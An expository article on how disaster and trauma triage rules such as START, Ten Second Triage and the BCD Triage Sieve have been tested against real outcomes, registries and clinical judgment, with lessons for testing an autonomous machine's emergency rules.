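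*Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a rule that ambulance crews would use in routine work to decide whether to bypass the nearest hospital and drive to a major trauma center. The versions lean toward different errors. They came from one project, but they differ in more than where the process ends. The study used the records of 2,607 injured patients in England and estimated that about 3.1% of such patients have injuries serious enough to benefit from the trauma center. The table applies each version's measured accuracy to 1,000 patients, 31 of whom have such injuries.

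| Version | Serious injuries found | Serious injuries missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 12 | 19 | 47 |
| Balanced | 18 | 13 | 126 |
| Sensitive | 22 | 9 | 235 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the specific version is the best choice. At 20 times, the balanced version is best, and at 40 times, the sensitive version is. A national committee of American surgeons recommends finding 95% of serious injuries with a specificity of at least 65%, but none of the 22 rules in the study found more than 72% of serious injuries. Economic studies have repeatedly favored high specificity instead, because serious injuries are rare and trauma centers are expensive.

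### Setting the cut-offs

Lowering START's limit of 30 breaths a minute would catch more urgent casualties but produce more false alarms. The limit matters only for casualties who have good circulation and follow commands, since the rest are immediate anyway. If missing an urgent casualty is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off would be the breathing rate above which more than 4.8% of this group need immediate treatment. A designer with enough data could find that rate.

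Cut-offs also have to cover every possible reading. START's flowchart has one branch for under 30 breaths a minute and another for over 30, but none for exactly 30. Bhalla and colleagues put 30 in the immediate group when they applied START to hospital records. Unlike a paramedic, who can decide on the spot, a programmer has to make this choice beforehand.

It makes little sense to set a cut-off more precisely than anyone can measure. A responder who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can get 28 or 32 but nothing in between, so one miscounted breath can change a casualty's category.

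### Why over-triage isn't free

Over-triage can harm the people who most need help by making them wait among patients who could have waited. Frykberg measured over-triage in the ten sets of bombings as the share of patients sent for immediate care who were not critically injured, and compared it with *critical mortality*, the share of critically injured survivors who later died. Over-triage averaged 53% and critical mortality 12.6%.

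Over-triage and the death rate among critically injured survivors rose together. After the 1974 pub bombings in Guildford, England, over-triage was 8% and none of the 22 critically injured survivors died. After the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, over-triage was 80% and 7 of 19 died. The correlation across all ten bombings was 0.92, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on a rising straight line.

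This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The ten data points include only 37 deaths, and two of the highest death rates come from one death among three critical patients and one among four. The bombings also differed in ways that affect both figures. Beirut and Cu Chi, a US base in Vietnam, were far from major hospitals, so medical teams had to evacuate nearly everyone, and many critical patients got treatment late. Isolation can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the correlation is still about 0.90 among the other eight bombings.

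None of the published reports on these bombings recorded any under-triage, so they can't show how many urgent patients a stricter rule would have missed. A designer would need to know that number before trying to reduce over-triage.

In the simulations in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), more over-triage could raise deaths among critical patients, lower them or have mixed effects, depending on its cause. For example, over-triage can rise because a rule has become more sensitive or because fewer of the casualties are critical. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to the available treatment teams affected deaths more than over-triage did. In another simulation, which Frykberg cites, cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% had no benefit.

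Over-triage probably leads to more deaths when treatment is scarce, but a designer can't estimate how many from the bombing data. The harm from a false alarm, F, depends on how busy the hospitals are. If a miss is normally 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and crowding makes each false alarm four times as bad, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 4 / 24, or about 17%. A designer could store one set of exits and cut-offs for ordinary days and another for when the hospitals are full.

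### Ten Second Triage

In April 2023 England's health service introduced two new rules for major incidents. NHS England's *Major Incident Triage Tools* (2023) describes a fuller one for health workers and a short one, Ten Second Triage, for anyone who arrives before them, including police officers and firefighters. The short rule doesn't involve measuring a pulse or counting breaths. According to NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool*, the responder asks:

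1. *Is the casualty walking?* If so, the priority is P3, the lowest.
2. *Is there severe bleeding?* If so, the responder applies pressure, packs the wound or puts on a tourniquet, and the priority is P1, the highest.
3. *Is the casualty talking?* If so, a penetrating injury to the front or back means P1, and anything else means P2.
4. *Is a casualty who isn't talking breathing?* The responder opens the airway if possible. A breathing casualty goes into the recovery position and is P1. For one who isn't breathing, the responder gives CPR if resources allow.

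The man with the broken wrist would be P3 and the unconscious woman P1, much as under START. But the stabbed man would be P1 instead of delayed, because he can talk and has a penetrating injury. An analysis of the 2015 Paris attacks found that rescuers had tended to give too low a priority to people with penetrating wounds to the trunk, and too high a priority to people with external bleeding that pressure could control.

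Speed was the main reason for leaving out measurements. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* argues that casualties who need help with severe bleeding or a blocked airway are unlikely to survive unless they get it within the first few minutes. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had criticized the "care gap" before such help arrives. NHS England adds that taking fewer measurements gives responders less to think about and lets people with little clinical training use the rule. Responders label a casualty "not breathing" rather than dead, which leaves the formal judgment to a health professional.

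The short rule was no less accurate than the fuller one in the staged incident where it took about a quarter of the time. It gave the right priority in 80.3% of assessments, compared with 79.3% for the fuller rule, and the two rules had similar rates of both kinds of triage error. Eleven of the 37 casualties needed life-saving treatment on the spot. Teams of ten using the short rule treated all eleven in 185 to 416 seconds, while the team using the fuller rule took 1,377 seconds.

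The fuller rule was tested by itself only in the first run, so later teams may have benefited from knowing the scene. They also had 30 minutes of training instead of 15. The casualties were mostly actors, and people who had developed the short rule helped write the study. The study shows convincingly that the short rule is quick, but it doesn't show that the rule saves lives.

The study also overstates how well its results support the idea that anyone can use the rule equally well. Police and fire teams working alone were right in 74% of assessments, and ambulance teams in 88%. Even so, a police officer who is 74% accurate may be far more useful than a paramedic who can't yet reach the scene.

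Malik used machine learning on national trauma records to build a short rule called Quick Triage. In those records, it had less over-triage than England's new, fuller rule, but military records lacked the data needed to test it on a separate group of patients.

### A tree for military checkpoints

Keller and Katsikopoulos built a decision tree for soldiers who must decide whether an approaching vehicle is a suicide attack. They examined 1,060 reports, published by WikiLeaks, of incidents in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. In 1,053 of the incidents the people in the vehicle were harmless, but soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks.

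The soldiers had mostly relied on one cue, whether the vehicle obeyed signals to slow down or stop. If it didn't, they usually escalated, from showing a weapon to a warning shot, a shot at the vehicle and finally lethal fire. The tree asks about the number of people in the vehicle first:

1. If there is more than one occupant, the vehicle is not hostile.
2. If a lone driver doesn't obey signals, the vehicle is hostile.
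3. If a lone driver obeys but there is another sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report, the vehicle is hostile. Otherwise it is not.

The cue in the first question came from earlier military writing on threat assessment, and the instructors and experienced soldiers whom Keller and Katsikopoulos interviewed all agreed that several occupants are a good sign of civilians. This makes sense because insurgents would waste attackers by putting two in one car. There was almost no data for fitting a statistical model, because the seven attack reports recorded the number of attackers but none of the other cues. Keller and Katsikopoulos designed the tree before they obtained any of the reports, so they are a fair test of it.

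| Harmless vehicles | Number | Actual civilian casualties | Classed as hostile by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| Lone driver, didn't obey | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver, obeyed, no other sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Lone driver, obeyed, another sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

The tree's first question settled 84% of cases, and the choice of exit for that question made a large difference. If the tree had classed every lone driver as hostile, it would have wrongly flagged 163 vehicles instead of 78.

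Keller and Katsikopoulos estimate that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60%. They assume that every harmless driver classed as hostile would be a casualty, which is too pessimistic, since soldiers hurt only 10 people in the 74 vehicles whose lone drivers didn't obey. But they also assume no casualties among the other 975 vehicles. Soldiers would still have shown weapons and fired warning shots at some of these, and the 857 incidents that went no further than that had caused 35 casualties. At that rate, the 975 vehicles would add about 40 casualties. The figure of 78 is therefore only a rough estimate, though the tree would probably still have prevented many injuries and deaths.

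It is unknown how many attackers the tree would catch. Each of the seven reports mentions only one attacker, so none of those vehicles would have passed as harmless at the first question, but an attacker who obeyed signals and showed no other sign of a threat would still get through. Seven cases are also few. Even if a third of attacks involved two people in the car, the chance of seeing seven lone attackers in a row would be about 6%. Attackers who learned the rule could start traveling in pairs. Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that the tree could then be changed, but soldiers might not discover the new tactic until an attack had succeeded.

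## Testing a rule in the field: the record of START triage

A designer has to test a rule on real cases to learn how often it is right. START had been in use for more than 20 years before researchers compared its results with what later happened to the victims of a whole disaster, a head-on collision between a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people in Placentia, California. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) describe *Does START triage work?* as the first such study of any disaster triage rule. Their abstract gives the year of the crash as 2003, but their methods section and the official accident report give the date as April 23, 2002.

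### The Placentia train collision

Much of the work was tracing the victims. Paramedics had tagged people red for immediate, yellow for delayed or green for minor. Kahn and colleagues used accident investigators' lists, county ambulance records and hospital logs to find out who got which tag, when each person left the scene and where they went. Paramedics had triaged 163 people. One died at the scene and 14 had missing or empty charts, which left 148 patients.

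Kahn and colleagues had decided in advance what would make each tag correct:

- *Immediate:* within six hours of reaching a hospital, the patient needed treatment for an immediate threat to life, such as a blood transfusion, help with breathing or surgery for internal injuries.
- *Delayed:* the patient needed no such treatment but stayed in the hospital for at least 24 hours.
- *Minor:* everyone else.

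| Tag at the scene | Truly immediate | Truly delayed | Truly minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

The tags matched the outcomes for 66 patients, or 44.6%. Paramedics over-triaged 79 patients and under-triaged 3. No color met both targets of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of triage, though, because tagging everyone green would have been right for 120 patients, or 81%, and would have left both of the truly immediate patients waiting.

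Of the three under-triaged patients, one had a chipped vertebra, one had a spinal cord injury but could still walk, and one had a concussion and a broken rib. All three stayed in the hospital for more than a day, but none needed intensive treatment.

START gave red tags to both immediate patients, so its sensitivity for that group was 100%. But two patients are very weak evidence. A rule with a sensitivity of only 16% would still tag both correctly about once in 40 tries, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.8% to 100%. Both patients died, one on arrival at the hospital and the other about six weeks later, so the study can't show that a red tag saved anyone.

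The tags did affect who reached a hospital first. Half of the red-tagged patients had arrived within 1.29 hours of the crash, compared with 2.35 hours for yellow and 2.33 for green. Yellow patients arrived no sooner than green ones, perhaps because nearly all the green patients left together on two large buses.

START was better at ranking patients than at labeling them. Among pairs of patients with different outcomes, the one with the more serious outcome had the higher tag 81% of the time, counting ties as half. A rule can put people in roughly the right order while placing most of them a category too high. The order is enough to decide who gets the next ambulance, but a hospital deciding how many surgeons to call in also needs accurate labels.

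The conditions were unusually good because a county disaster drill was due to start about an hour later and less than two miles away. Paramedics were therefore ready to triage large numbers of people, and many other helpers had already gathered.

### Errors of the rule and errors in applying it

A wrong tag can come from START itself or from a paramedic who didn't follow it. For most patients, Kahn and colleagues could not tell which was the cause. They could tell for seven people with red or yellow tags whose records mentioned that they had walked at the scene. Under START, all seven should have been tagged green, and all seven had minor injuries.

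The six red-tagged patients with minor injuries show that the causes can vary. Three may have briefly lost consciousness or could not remember the crash, though START's only test of mental status is whether a casualty can follow a command. One was taking exactly 30 breaths a minute, the rate for which START's flowchart has no branch. One had hit their head and had once had brain surgery, which is not among START's criteria. The records contain no reason for the sixth.

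Paramedics also seem to have treated people on backboards as unable to walk. This affected 32 patients, of whom 22 had minor injuries and 10 had something more serious. If all 32 could have walked, following START strictly would have prevented 22 cases of over-triage but added 10 cases of under-triage to the existing 3. Some of the departures from the rule may therefore have helped patients.

To separate the two kinds of error, a researcher needs to know three tags for each casualty: the one the responder gave, the one START prescribes for the casualty's true signs, and the one the outcome justified. The responder made an application error if the tag given differs from the one START prescribes, and the rule was wrong if the tag it prescribes differs from the one the outcome justified. Kahn and colleagues had the responders' tags and the outcomes, but rarely had enough detail to work out which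 tag START prescribed.

Drills mostly measure errors in applying the rule. In the full-scale exercises reported in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, responders using START triaged 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties correctly, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes a trial in which nonprofessional responders got 94.2% of paper cases right after a last-minute lesson in START. In another study, responders using the standard version of START got 87.1% of computer-based cases right.

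These results show that people can learn START quickly and follow it well in an exercise. They provide little evidence about whether a casualty with a given tag needs the treatment that goes with it, so it isn't surprising that they didn't predict the 44.6% in Placentia.

### A Taiwanese crash with the opposite errors

Another train crash produced almost the reverse pattern. *Simple triage and rapid treatment protocol for emergency department mass casualty incident* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied 47 victims who reached a hospital in Taiwan, where nurses triaged them with START on arrival. The tags matched the outcomes for 29 patients. The nurses over-triaged 2 and under-triaged 16.

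| Crash | Who applied START | Matched | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Paramedics at the scene | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Taiwan | Nurses at the hospital | 62% | 4% | 34% |

A designer could conclude from the California study alone that START is too cautious, or from the Taiwan study alone that it isn't cautious enough. Both studies tested the same rule, but they differed in who applied it, where they applied it and the reference standard. Lin and colleagues used a consensus-based standard instead of Kahn's list of treatments.

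START again identified every patient who went to intensive care or died in the emergency department (sensitivity 100%, specificity 97.8%). In a group of 47, that specificity implies that only one or two patients had either outcome.

Real disasters rarely leave many critically injured survivors to study. After the London bombings of July 2005, researchers applied START and two other rules to the records of 208 victims, only eight of whom were truly top priority. Each rule found four of the eight. With so few patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

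### What trauma registries add

Researchers can get many more serious cases from a *trauma registry*, a database of patients injured in ordinary accidents. They write the triage rule as a computer program, run it on each patient's recorded breathing, blood pressure and consciousness, and compare the result with the treatment the patient needed. Nobody applies the rule at a scene, so any error comes from the rule or the records.

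In *The civilian validation of the Modified Physiological Triage Tool (MPTT)*, Vassallo, Smith and colleagues (2017) tested START on data from 127,233 adults in the registry for England and Wales. Of these, 24,791 had needed at least one life-saving intervention. START flagged 7,139 of them, a sensitivity of 28.8%, and missed the other 71%. Of the 102,442 who had not needed one, it correctly left 96,609 unflagged, a specificity of 94.3%.

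That is a much worse result than either train crash suggested, but the test conditions were also quite unlike a disaster. The registry includes only people who stayed in the hospital for more than three days, needed intensive care or died. Vassallo and colleagues therefore assumed that none of them could walk, which left START's walking question untested. The registry doesn't record a pulse at the wrist, so they inferred one from blood pressure, and they took a low score on a coma scale to mean that a patient couldn't follow commands. The readings came from the hospital rather than the scene. The median patient was 61, and more than half had fallen from a height of less than 2 meters.

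Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools*, ran START and nine other rules on 195,709 patients from the same registry. They used readings taken before patients reached the hospital and a narrower definition of top priority that set time limits, such as a chest tube within two hours of arrival. This time START's sensitivity was 53.7% for patients aged 16 to 64 and 45.9% for older ones.

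The definition probably explains much of the difference. Vassallo and colleagues counted nursing care for a spinal injury and rewarming as life-saving interventions. Someone with a broken spine may breathe normally, have a good pulse and follow commands, so START can miss the danger. The patients who met Malik and colleagues' definition mostly had breathing trouble or reduced consciousness, both of which START checks. Of their top-priority patients, 85% had needed an advanced airway procedure, such as a breathing tube.

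Malik and colleagues' method may also have made some of the rules look more accurate than they were. If a crew had performed such a procedure at the scene, they recorded the patient as unable to breathe before running the rules. The procedure therefore helped determine both the rule's answer and the correct answer.

Changing the definition and the readings changed which rule looked better. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for four rules. CareFlight is Australian, the MPTT came from British military data, and British soldiers use the BCD Triage Sieve.

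| Rule | Vassallo and colleagues, all adults | Malik and colleagues, ages 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| START | 28.8% / 94.3% | 53.7% / 90.9% |
| CareFlight | 23.6% / 95.9% | 43.3% / 92.8% |
| MPTT | 57.6% / 71.5% | 49.9% / 59.1% |
| BCD Triage Sieve | not tested | 70.4% / 65.6% |

In the 2017 study, the MPTT identified twice as many urgent patients as START, and Vassallo and colleagues suggested adopting it. In the 2021 study, the MPTT identified fewer urgent patients than START and produced more than four times as many false alarms. Vassallo worked on both studies, which used the same registry.

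Malik and colleagues recommended the BCD Triage Sieve because it had the highest sensitivity. Malik reports that this work led England's health service to drop its older rules, and that the fuller rule the service introduced in 2023 is a civilian version of the BCD Triage Sieve. In *Triage in major incidents*, a later test on 57,979 patients from the registry, the BCD Triage Sieve was again the best of the existing rules, with a sensitivity of 68.2%.

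Whether the BCD Triage Sieve is better than START depends on the share of casualties who are urgent. In the registry, about 17% of patients aged 16 to 64 were top priority. At that share, the BCD Triage Sieve does less total harm if a missed patient is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. In Placentia, only 2 of 148 patients were truly immediate. If both rules kept their sensitivity and specificity from the registry, a miss there would have to be more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm for the BCD Triage Sieve to do less harm.

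German rules show the same trade-off. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* reports that a rule called PRIOR deliberately over-triages, while a modified version of START limits over-triage but misses some critically ill patients. LACA, a minimal rule for members of the public, was very good at recognizing people who were not critical but missed a substantial share of the severely injured, so its developers want medical professionals to correct its results.

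Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues combined the registry studies in *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents*. START identified 57.8% of critically injured patients, compared with 34.8% for the Triage Sieve, an older British rule. In a separate comparison with a British military rule, START identified only 43.9%, because that comparison used a different set of studies. A designer therefore can't quote a single sensitivity for START, even from pooled data.

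### Why the figures disagree

The largest summary of the evidence is *METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis of 32 studies. On average, people using START gave 73% of casualties the right tag, over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. *METASTART* concludes that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster triage tool.

That may be true, but the 73% is hard to interpret. *A Qualitative Assessment*, which apparently reviews the same 32 studies, found that most were simulations and that their reference standards were inconsistent. Averaging their results mixes how well people follow START in an exercise with how well its tags match real injuries. *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* reports that a planned comparison of accuracy across 15 studies would have been meaningless, and describes the differences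 between the studies instead.

A small change in the reference standard can remove a difference between two rules. In *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms* (Stuby, Fehlmann and colleagues, 2025), 67 people, mostly paramedics, triaged 30 simulated fire victims. A computer model calculated when each victim would die without treatment, and the correct tag was "immediate" for anyone who would die within 60 minutes. People using Sieve, the simpler British rule, tagged an average of 17.1 of the 30 victims correctly, and people using SwissPre, a more complex Swiss rule, tagged 15.5 correctly.

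When Stuby and colleagues rescored the same answers with the limit moved to 120 minutes, the gap shrank from 1.6 victims to 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulation may also have been unfair to SwissPre because none of the simulated victims had noisy breathing, a sign that SwissPre checks for and that smoke inhalation can cause.

The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies between studies. After an earthquake in Taiwan, researchers worked out START categories from the records of 105 patients. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* reports how well those categories predicted that a patient would go home from the emergency department, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 55%. The 82% is therefore the share of discharged patients whom START identified, not the share of serious cases. START identified 11 of the 20 patients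 who did not go home, so its sensitivity to the more serious cases was only 55%.

Over-triage varies even more with the total that researchers divide by. All four figures below come from the Placentia patients.

| Over-triaged patients | Divided by | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 79 with any tag that was too high | All 148 patients | 53% |
| 20 with a red tag who were not immediate | All 22 red tags | 91% |
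| The same 20 | All 146 patients who were not immediate | 14% |
| The same 20 | The 88 of those 146 who had red or yellow tags | 23% |

Kahn and colleagues calculated the specificity of the red tag from a total of 88 patients, because START first separates out the people who can walk and then sorts the rest. The result was 77%, whereas counting all 146 patients would have given 86%. The 14% in *METASTART* is presumably a share of all casualties, so the comparable Placentia figure is 53%, not the 14% in the table.

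Vassallo and colleagues, like Malik and colleagues, define over-triage as the share of urgent labels that are wrong. This share rises when urgent patients are rare, even if the rule works just as well. In Malik and colleagues' study, START's specificity was 91% for younger adults and 90% for older ones, but over-triage was 46% for the younger group and 77% for the older. Over-triage was higher in the older group because only about 6% of those patients were top priority, compared with 17% of the younger ones. In Placentia, even a rule with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity would have put about 88% of its red tags on the wrong people.

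Results also depend on whether people or a computer apply the rule, though neither always gives the better result. Bhalla and colleagues applied START to the hospital records of 100 trauma patients. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* reports that its sensitivity for immediate patients was 13.8%, which works out to 4 of 29. Paramedics' mistakes can't explain that result, because the rule was applied to records. In Placentia, paramedics who sometimes ignored the rule identified both immediate patients.

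Reviews from 2025 have not settled which rule is best. Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Management of mass casualty incidents*, screened 4,225 records for a German medical guideline and found no triage rule better than the others in every respect. They noted that the large registry studies did not come from disasters. Their only graded recommendation was that hospitals should train staff with an established triage system, and they consider randomized trials of triage almost impossible. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* also found no universally superior rule, but it rests on four earlier reviews, only one of which compared the accuracy of disaster triage rules. The other three dealt with emergency nurses, artificial intelligence and portable ultrasound.

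### Tests for a machine's emergency rule

None of these studies would be enough to approve a similar rule for an autonomous system, but together they suggest what a designer should test.

Before looking at any results, the designer should define a correct action in terms of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The definition should not depend on the rule's own inputs. For example, a test of emergency braking should count braking as correct if the car would otherwise have hit someone, not if its software had detected a pedestrian. The designer should then score the same test with another reasonable definition. If a different rule scores best, as happened with START and the MPTT, the designer has to justify the definition as well as the rule.

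The test must also include enough dangerous cases. The table uses the same kind of confidence interval as Kahn and colleagues to show how weak the evidence from a perfect record is when there are few such cases.

| Dangerous cases, all caught | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 72 | 95% |
| 370 | 99% |

At two immediate patients per disaster, reaching 72 would take 36 crashes like the one in Placentia. A car company can't wait for that many serious accidents, so it has to use staged and simulated ones. Like the trauma registries, these supply many cases, but the cases may not resemble the real ones. The company should therefore report results from real events separately, even if there are only a few.

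A computer can also make application errors, though it doesn't forget a step or count someone on a backboard as unable to walk. A sensor can measure a distance wrongly, a message can arrive late, or the software can fill in a missing reading with a default value. Testing the rule on perfect recorded data would miss these errors, and checking only that the machine followed its rule would miss any flaw in the rule itself. The designer should test the whole machine and record what it sensed, what was really there and what it did. After each failure, engineers can then rerun the rule on the true situation to see whether the rule or its inputs were at fault.

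False alarms need a different kind of test, run in ordinary operation, where danger is as rare as it will be in use. Suppose a braking rule catches 99% of real dangers and reacts to 1 in 1,000 harmless objects. If 1 object in 10,000 is a real danger, out of a million objects the car will brake hard for 99 dangers and about 1,000 harmless things. About 91% of its emergency stops will be needless, the same as the share of red tags that were wrong in Placentia. On a test track where half of the objects are dangerous, only about 0.1% of the same rule's stops would be needless.

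Whether 1,000 needless stops are acceptable depends on who has to deal with them, such as the drivers behind the car or the staff who help get it moving again. The designer should estimate how many false alarms these people can handle at once. The Placentia victims went to 13 hospitals. If the 20 patients with unnecessary red tags had all arrived at one small emergency department, they could have delayed treatment for the two who needed it immediately.

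## Comparing rules with judgment on the same kind of case

In one of the registry studies, START identified 54% of the younger adults who were top priority. To decide whether to use START, a designer also needs to know how many of the same patients experienced paramedics would have found. If they would have found 40% with as few false alarms, START is an improvement, but if they would have found 80%, it is worse.

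A fair comparison gives the rule and the judge the same cases, information and time, and scores both against the same reference standard. Few studies meet all these conditions. What counts as the same information also depends on the question being tested. A study could test whether judgment makes better use of the same readings, or whether someone who can look at the patient does better than a rule that uses three readings. Judgment could easily do worse than the rule in the first test but better in the second.

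A comparison can also mislead when one method is more cautious than the other. A cautious judge finds more urgent cases than a strict rule and raises more false alarms, without being any better at telling urgent cases from the rest. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting the rule's cut-off until both methods find the same share of urgent cases, then comparing false alarms. They can also compare the total harm from each method's errors.

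### First impressions in disaster exercises

Hart and colleagues ran an active-shooter exercise in which they randomized groups to START or to first impressions, with the same volunteers playing the victims for both methods. First impressions were about a third faster overall, taking 72 seconds per victim compared with 107 for START. For the most urgent victims, they took 94 seconds compared with 139. At the overall rates, a responder working alone through 30 casualties would save about 17 minutes by using first impressions.

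Hart and colleagues detected no difference in over-triage or under-triage, but the two methods disagreed only 17 times, so the study could have detected only a large difference. If exactly one method was right each time, the same method would have to be right in at least 13 of the 17 disagreements before chance became an unlikely explanation. Close agreement with START is also a modest achievement, because START is often wrong about real injuries and the two methods could share many of the same mistakes.

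Cheng, Staats and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of prehospital professional accuracy, speed, and interrater reliability*, compared judgment with five triage rules for children. They gave 107 ambulance workers and other responders in California written descriptions of 25 injured children and told them to imagine a bus crash. Each group had an hour's training in its own method. The "no algorithm" group learned what the four categories meant and then relied on overall impressions.

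| Method | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Seconds per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacco Triage Method | 89% | 2% | 9% | 26 |
| JumpSTART (START for children) | 80% | 9% | 11% | 14 |
| No algorithm | 77% | 16% | 7% | 12 |
| CareFlight | 74% | 10% | 16% | 12 |
| SALT | 70% | 16% | 13% | 11 |
| Pediatric Triage Tape | 68% | 6% | 26% | 19 |

Judgment ranked third of six in accuracy, but the scores don't all measure the same thing. Cheng and colleagues scored each rule's users against the answer that rule prescribes, but scored the group using judgment without an algorithm against a separate tool based on the treatment the children turned out to need.

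If JumpSTART's answers match the children's needs in 75% of cases, responders who apply it correctly 80% of the time would give the right category in about 60% of cases, plus a few where a mistake happened to produce the right category. In that case, judgment would have been much more accurate. But the no-algorithm group had an advantage, because its teachers had used the scoring tool to explain the categories.

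The measured times make the rules look faster than they would be in practice, because the descriptions included breathing and pulse rates that someone would otherwise have to count. Even so, the Sacco method, which adds up points for breathing, pulse and movement, was by far the slowest.

The no-algorithm group under-triaged 16% of cases, giving them too low a priority, and over-triaged 7%, which is a reason for caution about relying on judgment. A conference supplement that includes *Evaluation of mass casualty triage algorithms in a pediatric population* reports a similar weakness in South Australia. After training, people with a printed decision aid under-triaged 2.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for people without one. Over-triage was about the same, at 9.5% with the aid and 8.4% without. This is the clearest result in favor of a written rule among these exercises.

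### English ambulance crews and their checklists

Rules and judgment are harder to compare on real patients, because nobody can treat the same person twice. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2024) got around this by comparing what crews did with what they would have done if they had followed their checklists. The study comes from the same project as the English rules for bypassing the nearest hospital. It covered 2,757 injured patients, of whom 959 had injuries serious enough to benefit from a major trauma center. A crew's decision counted as positive if they took the patient to a trauma center and called ahead.

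The crews identified 46.7% of the serious injuries, with a specificity of 94.5%. Fuller and colleagues also programmed each ambulance service's checklist and ran it on the patients' records. The table uses only the mandatory parts of the checklists, which cover vital signs and, in most services, visible injuries.

| Ambulance service | Crews: sensitivity / specificity | Checklist: sensitivity / specificity |
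|---|---|---|
| London | 68% / 89% | 56% / 85% |
| Yorkshire | 51% / 94% | 52% / 84% |
| West Midlands | 48% / 98% | 46% / 88% |
| South Western | 26% / 98% | 33% / 92% |

In the West Midlands, the crews found about as many serious injuries as the checklist and raised far fewer false alarms. About 3.1% of patients had a serious injury, so among 1,000 patients, the checklist would find 14 of the 31 serious injuries and raise 121 false alarms, while the crews would find 15 and raise 22 false alarms. In the South West, the crews missed more serious injuries than the checklist but raised fewer false alarms. The checklist does less total harm there only if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

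The two halves of the table cover different patients. Fuller and colleagues ran every checklist on all 2,757 patients from the four regions, but could score each service's crews only on their own 622 to 801 patients. Crews' sensitivity fell with patients' age, from 81% for those under 16 to 23% for those over 90, so a service with younger patients would look better than one with older patients even if its crews were no more skilled. Running each checklist only on its own service's patients would remove the problem.

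The crews' judgment wasn't independent of the checklists either, because the crews had been trained on them and could consult them. Services with more sensitive checklists also had more sensitive crews. The checklist results, in turn, depended on what crews had chosen to write down. So the study compares mechanical use of a checklist with the judgment of crews who knew the checklist and could depart from it.

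Making the rule more cautious did not solve the problem. Three of the checklists end with a list of special circumstances in which crews should consider a trauma center but don't have to choose one. When Fuller and colleagues treated every item on this list as mandatory, sensitivity rose to between 84% and 87% but specificity fell to 28% or 29%, so crews evidently used those items selectively.

Some of the crews' misses were less serious than the 46.7% suggests. When the reference standard was the need for an urgent intervention, their sensitivity was 80% and specificity 94%. The checklists' sensitivity also rose. But the variation between services, from 26% to 68%, is a drawback of leaving decisions to people. A patient's chance of reaching a trauma center seems to have depended partly on which service answered the call.

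### Nurses and warning scores in Rome

Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, used a much larger sample and tested both methods on the same patients. They studied 361,927 visits to a Rome emergency department between 2015 and 2024. In 1.17% of these visits, the patient died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. They compared the priority the triage nurse assigned on arrival with five *early warning scores*, which add up points for abnormal vital signs.

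As in the Placentia study, the main measure was how often the patient with the worse outcome had the higher priority, counting ties as half. The nurses got 87.2%. ViEWS, the best of the five scores, got 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other four scores did worse than the nurses.

This measure puts the nurses at a slight disadvantage because the study grouped their decisions into three levels, which produces many ties, while a warning score has many more levels. Comparing single cut-offs avoids the problem. The nurses' top category included 59.5% of the patients who died or entered intensive care, and about 12,500 patients who did neither. A ViEWS cut-off of 6 points included almost the same share, 59.7%, but also more than 21,000 patients who did neither.

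The nurses were better than all five scores at predicting who would enter intensive care, but worse than four of them at predicting who would die. One possible explanation is that the nurses' accuracy was partly self-fulfilling, because labeling a patient as an emergency can make that patient more likely to get an intensive care bed. Bonadia and colleagues also suggest that nurses give priority to people whom quick treatment can help, who may not be the people most likely to die. The patients' ages fit this explanation, since those who died within 24 hours had a median age of 81, while those who entered intensive care had a median age of 68.

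A designer would have to decide which of these outcomes matters. For a machine that sends help, predicting who will benefit is more useful than predicting who will die, so a designer who scored methods only on how well they predict deaths could reject the better one.

The nurses had to be certified, take vital signs and follow a regional triage manual. Under the manual, they had to look for particular emergencies, such as heart attacks and strokes, and also use their expert judgment. The result therefore supports judgment within a structured system, but doesn't show how well the same nurses would have done without that structure.

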